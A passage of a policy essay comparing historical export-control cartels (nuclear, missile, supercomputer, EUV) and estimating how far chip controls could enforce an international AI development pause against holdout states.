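China's EUV project is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made a chip. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, but people involved in the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One Chinese team's light source has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. The bank UBS also doubts that China will match ASML's best machine this decade (The Next Web, *UBS says China is unlikely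 to match ASML's top tool this decade*). Even if the prototype makes chips by 2030, commercial production could still take years, as it did for ASML.

SMIC would have put EUV into commercial use in 2022 if it had received a machine in 2019 and taken three years. Measured from 2022, the forecasts of 2037–44 imply a delay of 15 to 22 years, among the longest for any technology under a supplier cartel. But an EUV machine is only a means of making chips, and SMIC has partly compensated for not having one by using older machines.

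A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, the MATCH Act, would ban selling those older immersion machines to leading Chinese chipmakers and servicing the ones they already own. It had not become law by August. If the allies joined in, the servicing ban could affect Chinese output much sooner than a ban on new machines, because nearly all of China's advanced chips are made with ASML equipment.

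### Models only months behind

Comparisons of AI models usually measure how long the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, took to match the best closed model. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so this lag is a reasonable proxy for China's lag behind the United States.

Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of 4 months since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and shows the lag falling from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

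*How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private results are probably a better guide to general ability, because developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have not released. A range of two to ten months is safer than any single figure, and even ten months is far shorter than the lag in chipmaking.

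### Why the two gaps are so different

Chinese laboratories needed enough computing power to develop their models, but it has made little difference who manufactured the chips. They had several sources, so this year's models did not depend on Chinese-made EUV machines.

Some of it came from stockpiles and legal purchases. Chinese firms ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia's permitted chips for 2023–24. They connected large numbers of weaker chips to do the work of fewer strong ones, as India's C-DAC had done with PARAM. One expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno thought a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more permitted chips to match 1,000 of the best. Using the extra chips raises costs more than it delays the work.

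**Smuggling** gave China more chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis estimates restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. A batch of chips can fit in a shoebox, but an EUV machine is too large, and too dependent on its maker's engineers, to smuggle this way.

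Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in foreign data centres and train models on them without smuggling anything into China. SemiAnalysis expects that under the November 2026 rule they may train models in China and use overseas data centres to run them for customers.

**Efficiency** reduces the amount of computing a follower needs. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer calculations each year. Suppose the leader uses R times as much training compute as the follower, and the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. If both know the same methods, the follower reaches the leader's level after

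lag in years = log R / log g

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls fourfold a year, a laboratory with a quarter of the leader's compute is one year behind, and one with half is six months behind. A three-month lag would mean the leader had only about 1.4 times as much compute. If the leader's real compute advantage is larger, either something else is helping the follower or the tests overstate the follower's capability.

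One likely source of help is distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. A developer asks the rival's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It gets some of the benefit of the rival's training without paying for all of it, and no chips cross a border. Distillation works only once the rival's model is available to question, so it is better for following closely than for overtaking. None of the estimates of the gap measures how much of China's progress came from distillation.

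As with Soviet computers, the gap behind American technology suggests an upper limit on the delay, in this case two to ten months for Chinese models. This limit is less certain than the Soviet one because Chinese laboratories design their own models, and one of them might have overtaken the Americans with unlimited chips. If unrestricted chip sales would only have let them catch up, the controls had delayed China's best public models by less than a year as of late 2026.

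## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below lists the main estimates of delay, with a rating of the evidence for each. "Good" means that dated records support the estimate, "fair" means that the estimate compares a firm date with a plausible benchmark, and "weak" means that the range is mostly judgement.

| Target | What suppliers refused | Milestone | Estimated delay | Evidence | How the target got round it |
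|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Computers and chipmaking machines | Electronics manufacturing | Perhaps a few years | Weak | Smuggling, copying, neutral sellers |
| Soviet Union | Supercomputers | Owning one | At least 7 years | Weak | Designed weapons that did not need them |
| India | Nuclear supplies after 1974 | Deliverable bomb | 0–3 years | Weak | Already made its own plutonium |
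| India | Reactor parts, heavy water | Power reactors | 1–5 years each | Good at the low end | Own factories, Soviet and smuggled supplies |
| India | Supercomputer | Weather service's computer | At most 2.5 years | Good | Accepted a smaller Cray |
| India | Supercomputer | Research institute's computer | 1–4 years | Good | PARAM, built from imported chips |
| India | Rocket engine know-how | Launcher's first flight | At most 3 years | Fair | Finished Russian engines |
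| India | Rocket engine know-how | Flight of its own engine | 6–12 years | Weak | Developed one itself |
| Pakistan | Reprocessing plant | Plutonium in quantity | At most 18–20 years | Fair | Chinese help with a reactor |
| Pakistan | Reprocessing and enrichment plants | First bomb | 2–5 years, at most 8 | Weak | Stolen designs, separate parts, Chinese help |
| Pakistan | Western missiles | Working missiles | Probably little | Weak | Chinese help |
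| South Africa | Enriched uranium | First nuclear device | At most 2.5 years | Fair | Own enrichment plant |
| South Africa | Fighter aircraft | New generation of fighter | At least 7 years | Fair | Rebuilt old aircraft with Israeli help |
| North Korea | Nuclear equipment | First test | 0–6 years | Weak | Reactor based on a published design |
| North Korea | Centrifuge parts | Enrichment plant | 0–5 years | Weak | Khan's network, smuggling |
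| North Korea | Missile technology | Intercontinental missile | 0–7 years | Weak | Engine of Soviet design |
| China | EUV machines | Viable 5 nm chips | 1–4 years so far | Weak | Older immersion machines |
| China | EUV machines | EUV in commercial use | 15–22 years, forecast | Weak | Building its own |
| China | AI chips | Best public AI models | Under 1 year | Fair | Stockpiles, smuggling, renting, distillation |

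Averaging these figures wouldn't make sense, since some are maximums and others minimums. But the delays to a first bomb are fairly short, probably five years or less in each case. Most of the delays of seven years or more are to a particular advanced machine, such as a supercomputer, a jet fighter or an EUV machine. This is partly because a government can reach a bomb by more than one route, as Pakistan did.

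Several studies of such patterns across many countries disagree about how much denial matters. The cases can help test their explanations, especially where suppliers refused the same country two different things, because the country's wealth, government and determination were roughly the same in both.

### Old technology and moving frontiers

The strongest case against relying on denial comes from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret American and British government studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that nearly any state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled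 materials. The technology had not changed while ordinary manufacturing had improved, so the barrier had gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

Summaries of Kemp's paper count the successes differently because they measure different things. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, and counts 21 programmes.

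American officials had foreseen this. Around 1960, the Union Carbide Nuclear Company studied how quickly other countries could use centrifuges to make bomb material, and concluded that even a country with as little industry as Cuba could do so within eight years with a larger country's help. A report by the company, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), said that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build.

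Kemp's explanation fits North Korea, which built its plutonium reactor from a 1950s British design. But a state that can build something may still take years to do it. Pakistan had stolen designs and a list of suppliers, and still needed six years to get from its first enriched uranium to a fully working plant. The countries that succeeded in Kemp's study also included Italy and Sweden, which had much stronger industries than most targets of an embargo. He accepts that controls force a state to spend time solving problems itself, and that they help keep better centrifuges from spreading. His study is good evidence that denial can't prevent a determined state from enriching uranium, but it doesn't show that denial causes no delay.

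Technology that keeps advancing is harder to catch up with. South Africa could keep its old Mirages flying, but it could not turn them into next-generation fighters. China can make 7 nm chips with older machines, but each further advance is harder without EUV.

Rapid progress can also help the target. Faster commercial chips soon undermined the limits on supercomputers. AI models have advanced faster than anything else in the table, yet China's best are only months behind. Rapid progress therefore lengthens the delay mainly when each advance depends on equipment that only the suppliers can make. It adds much less delay when advances spread through publications, products on open sale or the answers a rival's model gives.

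### Know-how and outside help

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2009) found in *Importing the Bomb* that foreign help made a large difference to which countries got nuclear weapons. He used yearly data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He defined "sensitive" assistance as help with designing or building a weapon, a significant supply of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He did not count ordinary reactors or scientific exchanges. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance, including Israel from France, China from the Soviet Union, and Pakistan from France and China.

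He then estimated how such help changed a country's chance of acquiring a bomb in any given year, allowing for its income, industry, rivals, alliances, type of government and trade. Help raised that chance by 711 percent. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, it raised the chance by 338 percent, to about 4.4 times what it would have been without help. The smaller figure is more relevant to a determined buyer.

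It is tempting to turn that figure into years. If the chance of success stays the same from year to year, the average wait is one divided by that chance. If help multiplies the chance by h, then losing the help multiplies the wait by h:

delay = (h − 1) × average wait with help

If a country would need five years on average with help, and h is 4.4, refusing the help would delay it by 17 years. But Kroenig's 95 percent confidence interval for h runs from about 1.1 to 17, so the delay could be anywhere from seven months to 80 years. That range makes the calculation useless for forecasting.

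The margin is so wide because only nine countries acquired the bomb in those years, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig checked that his result did not depend on any one of the three. He also compared the countries that received help with similar ones that did not, and found an even larger effect. Still, suppliers may prefer to help governments that are already determined and competent, and data on income and alliances would not show that. His coding is also generous in places, such as when he counts France as having helped Pakistan from 1974, although France never finished the plant.

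Kroenig's explanation of why outside help matters is more useful than his percentages. Running a centrifuge plant takes practical skills that engineers learn by trial and error, and a supplier can pass them on in person. When China helped Pakistan with enrichment, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

India's rocket programme is the best test of this idea, because Russia sold it finished engines but withheld the know-how. The refusal probably delayed India's own engine at least twice as long as it delayed the launcher. Withholding know-how matters less when the target already has the skills, as South African factories did when they obtained the howitzer designs.

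A target can also hire people with the know-how, as SMIC did when it recruited a former TSMC executive. This works only if the target can tell which experts are competent. After the Second World War, Argentina recruited at least 184 German scientists and engineers (Hymans 2013, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*). President Juan Perón then gave a secret fusion laboratory to Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications. Richter announced a breakthrough, but he had misread his own experiment, and Perón lost the support of Argentina's own physicists.

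Outside patrons usually shorten the delay, but they can supply only what they have. Israel could help South Africa with missiles and old Mirages, but not with a modern fighter engine.

### Weak industry and bad management

Kemp and Kroenig start from what a state can make or buy. Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, thinks how a government treats its scientists matters more. He studied the seventeen nuclear weapons projects that a country's leaders had clearly committed to. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about seventeen years on average.

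Hymans attributes this slowdown mainly to mismanagement. In the early projects, scientists largely controlled their own work. Most of the later ones were in developing countries whose rulers could easily overrule technical staff and reward loyalty over competence. The countries that failed had an average income per person of $5,520 at the start of their projects, compared with $3,773 for those that succeeded, so money does not explain the difference. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. Inspectors found much of Libya's centrifuge equipment still in its packing crates.

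China is Hymans's most striking example of good management. The Soviet Union helped its programme from 1958 to 1960, supplying key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, then suddenly stopped. China still tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its original target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its scientists from political interference. The parts the Soviets had delivered must have helped too, but the case shows that a programme can lose its patron and still finish on time.

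The slowdown also began at about the same time as the supplier cartels, so suppliers' refusal to sell might explain it instead. Hymans rejects this, arguing that the controls were weak until the early 1990s, long after projects had begun to struggle. Pakistan's purchases show that he is right about the trade in parts. But by the late 1970s suppliers had become much less willing to sell complete enrichment and reprocessing plants, which a poorly run programme needs more than a well-run one does.

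His average for the later successes also comes from just three countries, which are very different. South Africa took about five years from its 1974 decision and Pakistan took at least twelve, so the average depends heavily on North Korea, which spent eight years under a negotiated freeze.

Kroenig instead found a strong link with industry. He counted a country as industrialised if it made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Such countries were about thirty times as likely as others to acquire a bomb in a given year, a larger effect than foreign assistance had. His model did not include management, while Hymans compared incomes but not industrial capacity. Countries with large industries often have competent officials as well, so Kroenig and Hymans may each have attributed some of one factor's effect to the other.

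Weak industry or management makes a programme late, but it does not necessarily lengthen the delay caused by suppliers refusing to sell. A state that could not have used the equipment anyway loses little when suppliers refuse to sell it. Libya, for example, could not use the centrifuges it bought, but might have managed if a supplier had built the plant and stayed to run it. Refusal therefore delays a weak state much more when suppliers would otherwise have provided a working plant with trained staff than when they would have sold it only parts.

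Denial probably delays a country most when it can use a machine well but can't yet make one. India in the 1970s was in that position with reactor components, as South Africa was with fighters and China is with lithography.

The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues in her doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014), that leaders repeatedly decide whether to speed up or pull back as resources and threats change, rather than pursuing a bomb as fast as they can until they succeed or fail. Supply controls can influence those decisions as well as the engineering, by making a programme so slow or expensive that leaders lose patience with it. Condor II is a plausible example, since its rising cost made it easier for Argentina and Egypt to abandon. But these decisions also make it hard to tell how much delay the controls caused, because a programme that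 leaders have put on hold looks much like one that is waiting for parts.

### Sellers who compete and sellers who cooperate

Eliza Gheorghe attributes the spread of nuclear weapons to competition among sellers. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), she traced who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1939 and 2014. She used sources in eight languages, including documents from twenty archives, and studied India, South Korea and Romania in detail.

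She argues that sellers care most about market share, so a buyer can play them off against one another to get a better product, a lower price and looser conditions. Only the great powers can stop this, by organising the sellers into a cartel. This is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several powers are bitter rivals.

India was very good at playing sellers off against one another. In 1955, while the United States was hoping to sell India a reactor, the head of the Indian nuclear programme accepted an invitation to Moscow, and Indian officials later told the Americans how generous the Soviet terms were. India also let the British know that France was offering a reactor. Britain supplied the designs for a better one, and India kept more control over the technology.

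Gheorghe finds that seven of the ten countries that ever built nuclear weapons did so between 1945 and 1974, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. Two more built them by 1990, and only one between 1991 and 2014. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after 1975. The timing fits her theory, but it also fits explanations based on the NPT and the threat of American sanctions, which Miller credits, because both date from the same decade.

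Her data also cover only complete facilities. They can show that the open market for enrichment plants largely closed, but not that buyers such as Pakistan, which bought its plant in parts, could no longer get what they needed.

Gheorghe and Kroenig also disagree about India. She considers American reprocessing technology essential to the 1974 test, while he does not list India among the countries that received sensitive assistance. If she is right, four of his nine nuclear states received it. Findings from samples this small depend heavily on a few judgements.

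The cases support her point about rivalry, since the war in Afghanistan made Washington more lenient towards Pakistan, and the war in Ukraine made Moscow more lenient towards North Korea. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, names Russia, China and North Korea as the most important secondary suppliers, and judges that the usual controls barely affected their sales, though the controls sometimes slowed a buyer or raised its costs.

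Having few suppliers delays a buyer only if all of them refuse to sell. Only two countries made supercomputers in the 1980s, but India still got one because the United States decided to sell. China's long wait for EUV machines likewise depends as much on the Dutch government's refusal to allow their export as on ASML's monopoly.

Even a united cartel has to set a limit on what it restricts, and buyers look for substitutes just below that limit, such as PARAM's chips and Pakistan's unfinished centrifuge parts. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that smuggling networks adapt in the same way, so officials are usually reacting to the previous method. A substitute can greatly shorten the delay and still be worse than the original, as the weather service found with its PARAM.

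The timing of controls may matter as much as unity among suppliers. The main controls on India, South Africa and North Korea came when their nuclear programmes were well under way, so suppliers could withhold only what each programme still lacked. By contrast, China had no EUV machines when the embargo on them began, and South Africa had none of the newer fighters when its arms embargo began.

However, starting early is not enough by itself. The National Security Archive's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* reports that Washington opposed Brazil's attempt to buy centrifuges from West Germany in 1954. But by 1979, according to Kroenig, Germany was helping Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing.

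### A single leak or a steady supply

A cartel can lose control of a design in one leak. A.Q. Khan needed only one set of Urenco's drawings, and North Korea may have needed only a few Soviet rocket engines. But a programme has to keep buying fuel, spare parts and other supplies it uses up, and each purchase gives the suppliers another chance to intervene.

The evidence that repeated purchases give a cartel leverage comes mainly from India, where shortages of heavy water and uranium held back reactors. But India kept the Tarapur power station running by going from one fuel supplier to the next, so a cartel has this leverage only if no other seller will step in.

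The effect is also easy to miss in a table of dates, because a shortage of fuel or spare parts often reduces the number of working reactors, aircraft or bombs a country has rather than delaying its first one. The estimates above therefore understate what this kind of denial can do.

### Causes that come together

The long delays are hard to explain because the cases share so many possible causes. EUV machines and modern fighters have few makers, take years of practical experience to build, and belong to fields that keep advancing. Each was also embargoed before the target had received any. The simple centrifuge differs on almost all these points. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each factor contributes, or whether the number of suppliers would matter much if the know-how were easy to acquire.

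The same problem affects North Korea, where poverty, bad management, negotiated halts and embargoes all overlapped. The exception is the eight-year delay from its plutonium freeze, which came from an agreement, not a refusal to sell.

The best available evidence comes from comparing different items within the same country, and these comparisons suggest that know-how and substitutes mattered most. South Africa, for instance, replaced its artillery but not its fighters, and China found other sources of computing power but not of EUV machines. The comparisons are imperfect because the item that was harder to make usually also had fewer sellers.

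## What the record implies for enforcing an AI pause through chips

Several researchers have proposed that governments agree to halt the most advanced AI development and withhold chips from any state that doesn't join. The older supplier cartels are only a partial guide to how well this would work, because they mostly slowed particular countries or kept them behind. A pause would have to keep every country below a fixed level of capability for as long as it lasted.

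### Three proposals

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no approval.

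Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. They would ban some research into better AI methods and deny non-members both AI chips and the machines for making them. If a country moved towards superintelligence anyway, MIRI proposes that the coalition impose sanctions, then use cyber operations, and finally seize or disable the hardware. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and create powers that governments could abuse.

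Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a looser "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would sell large numbers of the best AI chips only to countries that complied with an international agency's safety rules. Compliant countries could keep training frontier models, so the agreement resembles the Zangger Committee's conditions on nuclear sales more than a pause. A coalition that had paused could still restrict chip sales to holdouts in the same way. Belfield thought the agency's members would more likely be American allies, without China.

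*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine export controls, production quotas, a register of chips and their buyers, and limits built into the chips. For instance, a chip might stop working after a set number of operations.

Chips with built-in controls are still years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. One estimate cited by Ansari is that built-in controls would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. They would not affect ordinary chips that a holdout already owned. For some years, then, a coalition would depend on the same tools as the older cartels, such as export licences, customs checks and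 inspectors.

### Keeping a lead and holding a line

Controls can preserve a lead while the target country improves every year, as long as the leader improves as quickly. But if a pause halts the leader in January and a country eight months behind continues at its old pace, the second country catches up in September and can pull ahead in October. The pause would then have failed, even if the chip controls were working as well as before.

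Scher and colleagues accept this point. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, an article on countries' efforts to build their own AI, write that a determined state "can always build last year's model". A government trying to stay ahead of a rival can tolerate this, because by then it has this year's model. During a long pause, however, last year's model is also the best anyone has, so a holdout that can build it needs only one more advance to exceed the pause's limit.

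A pause also has to hold everywhere. Nuclear suppliers failed to stop Pakistan but can still take some credit for the countries that never tried to build a bomb. Scher and colleagues agree that the NPT probably limited the number of nuclear states, but they consider a single superintelligence, built anywhere, as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. On that view, the coalition has to stop every attempt, and the older cartels seldom stopped a determined buyer. It has to do this only for as long as the pause lasts, but MIRI's researchers think that could be decades and that five years might not be enough.

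### How chips compare with earlier goods

AI chips have fewer makers than nuclear goods, which favours the coalition. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. ASML is the only source of EUV machines, and three companies dominate the fast memory that the chips need. If the United States, China and their close trading partners all joined, the coalition would include all these firms. Pakistan could get centrifuge parts from ordinary engineering companies, but a country outside the coalition would have no equivalent source of advanced chips.

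The short useful life of chips gives only limited help in enforcing a pause. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them outdated within years or even months. Outdated chips are a serious handicap in a race, but a holdout can still use them during a pause. Unless it breaks, a chip that can do a tenth of the necessary work today can still do a tenth of it in three years, however good the newest chips have become.

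The moving frontier also helps less in a pause, because a holdout trying to reach a fixed threshold doesn't need the best chips. It can use more of the older ones, as C-DAC did with PARAM, and pay more for electricity.

Existing chip stocks are the coalition's first problem. Smugglers may already have taken about a million restricted Nvidia chips into China, and other countries have bought theirs legally. MIRI's draft deliberately exempts small groups of chips. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to complete a training run of 10²² operations and nearly two years to complete one of 10²⁴. The longer run would be slow but not impossible for a patient government.

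An owner could also spread a training run over many sites. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an openly released language model, could have disguised its training as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each, the level at which MIRI's inspectors would start to scrutinise a run. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over the internet, using sites on several continents, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier models.

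Renting is easier to stop, because the machines stay on members' territory. The United States did not start restricting it for Chinese companies until November 2026, so there is little evidence of how well such rules work. The coalition's hardest problem is that developers keep finding ways to do the same training with less computing.

### How long a holdout would take

Suppose that a holdout has a fraction f of the computing power it needs to reach the line. Better methods divide the need by g each year, while the holdout's own stock of chips is multiplied by h. After t years it has f × (gh)ᵗ of what it needs, and it reaches the line when this equals 1:

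t = ln(1/f) / ln(gh)

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier development in 2026. If that is roughly what the line requires, a holdout with 100 comparable chips has f = 1/1000. The table shows how many years different holdouts would take if they neither gained nor lost chips (h = 1).

| Share of needed computing | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
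| 1/1000 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 1/4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Cutting a holdout's chips by 90% delays the holdout by only 1.3 years if efficiency grows sixfold each year (g = 6), and by 3.3 years if efficiency doubles each year (g = 2). Slowing the efficiency gains causes a longer delay, because a fall in g from 6 to 2 makes every holdout's wait about two and a half times as long.

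The holdout's stock of chips can also change. If a fifth of them broke each year and could not be replaced (h = 0.8), the smallest holdout in the table would need almost 15 years at g = 2 instead of 10. If smugglers doubled its stock every year (h = 2), it would need five years. Export bans alone could keep a holdout below the line indefinitely only if gh is 1 or less, which means its chips wear out at least as fast as its methods improve.

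The value of g is very uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute alone, and attributed the remaining improvement to better methods and data. Their central estimate of g is 6, meaning that the compute needed for a given capability falls six-fold a year, but the three families gave such different answers that the range runs from 1 to 50. If g is 1, our smallest holdout never reaches the target capability, and if g is 50, it does so in less than two years.

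Most other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts efficiency gains at about threefold a year, based on the cost of running models of a given ability, not training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate alongside two others, equivalent to roughly threefold and fourfold a year.

There is also no agreement on how much computing a dangerous system would need. If it would need ten times as much as today's frontier systems, each holdout belongs one row higher in the table, which adds 1.3 to 3.3 years. If it would need less than today's frontier systems, the pause has started too late.

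### Would a research ban slow the gains?

Efficiency gains would also weaken the treaty's limits. At g = 3, a single H100 could do after two and a half years what 16 could do at the start. Within a few more years, ordinary home computers would begin to matter, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They therefore treat a ban on some AI research as essential, although they call such bans "normally a bad idea". They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about seven-fold by itself.

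Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress is proportional to effort, a reduction to 10 percent lowers g from 6 to about 1.2, and a holdout with a thousandth of the needed computing takes 39 years to reach the line. If progress follows the square root of effort, because many researchers duplicate one another's work, g falls only to about 1.8 and the holdout takes 12 years. Both delays are much better for the coalition than the four years the holdout would take at a g of 6.

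But a ban would be hard to verify. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of some of the most important advances depends on the scale of training, so a secret laboratory with few chips might be unable to find out which of its ideas mattered.

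Those calculations also assume that the holdout's progress slows along with everyone else's. But the ban does not bind its researchers, so it matters more how quickly they could improve their methods alone. The published estimates of g describe an industry with huge computers and thousands of specialists who copy one another. A country with 100 chips would have little of this, and during a pause it could no longer read about the leaders' latest methods or train on their newest models' answers.

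But catching up can be very fast. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the computing needed to match an existing level of performance fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, even the smallest holdout would reach the line in about two years. A commenter on the post thought the figures too high, partly because developers tune newer models to the tests, but agreed that three-fold was too low. The main objection to applying these rates to a pause is that followers in those years had leaders to learn from. A holdout could make such gains once, using methods and models that are already public, but would then have to make further advances itself.

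A g of between 1.5 and 3 seems a reasonable guess for a small, isolated holdout once it has absorbed what is public. If it started with a thousandth of the computing it needed, it would then take 6 to 17 years to close the gap. No study has measured the rate for a country in that position, and AI could make the guess obsolete. Scher expects AI systems to do much, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A holdout with a capable open-weight model would then need far fewer scientists, but it couldn't train a new model on the chips it was using to run that one.

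The older cases suggest that enforcers should watch people as closely as chips. One metallurgist with stolen drawings and a list of suppliers gave Pakistan its centrifuges, and SMIC narrowed its gap partly by hiring from its competitors. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI. MIRI proposes making it illegal for them to help a holdout and funding other work for them. This should be easier than guarding a design that one person can carry.

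### Small holdouts and China

The most favourable row of the table describes a country with very few chips, but many possible holdouts have more. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, leaving a tenth for all other countries. The European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. If the EU built one and stayed outside the agreement, its f would already be close to 1 and an export ban would come too late. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with large numbers of advanced chips join.

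China would be a different problem if it stayed outside the coalition, because its best public models are only two to ten months behind the American ones, it has experienced laboratories, and it makes some of its own chips. If it had a quarter of the computing needed to reach the line, and each year increased that stock by half and made its methods three times as efficient, it would get there in about 11 months. Withholding EUV machines might delay its chip factories into the late 2030s, but that would hardly affect a date so close. No plausible tightening of chip controls would stretch a delay of months into decades, so a long pause needs China's agreement.

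If China joined, the coalition would control nearly all chip production, but the main risk would then come from its own members. The United States and China would keep their data centres, so either could break out of the agreement quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled the chips and factories, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose not to propose this because they wanted to preserve safe uses of AI and thought inspections could give enough warning.

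### Would the coalition hold?

Lind and Mastanduno warn in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that control lists tend to grow because civilian and military technology overlap, each crisis brings demands to punish the target, and politicians compete to look tough. A former Biden official described a daily struggle to keep the controls narrow under pressure from the Pentagon and other agencies. Longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reasons to leave.

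A pause would have to expand its controls even if no politician wanted broader ones, because at g = 3 the limits on training must fall by two-thirds each year to remain equally strict. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can block a decision. Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement show how easily one member can stop a shared control list from keeping up with technology, and such vetoes would weaken a pause much sooner.

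The costs would also fall unevenly. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States needs to offset what its present controls cost Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose firms sell heavily to China. A coalition that included China would remove much of that grievance, but a ban on large training runs would create another by reducing demand for the chips and machines that these countries make.

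Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion drives countries to find other suppliers. In June 2026 the United States required the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. The French president warned that Europe could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the mere possibility of Washington switching off GPS led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

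But they find no country besides the United States and China on a credible path to building frontier AI independently. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and still depends on American chips. Europe could build its own navigation satellites, but a country that refused to join a pause would have to reproduce a chip industry that even China has not mastered after years of trying. Countries that fear being cut off will probably build many data centres before any of them builds a rival to TSMC. Those data centres are the more immediate danger to a pause, because each one whose owner refuses to join the coalition adds to the stock of chips outside it.

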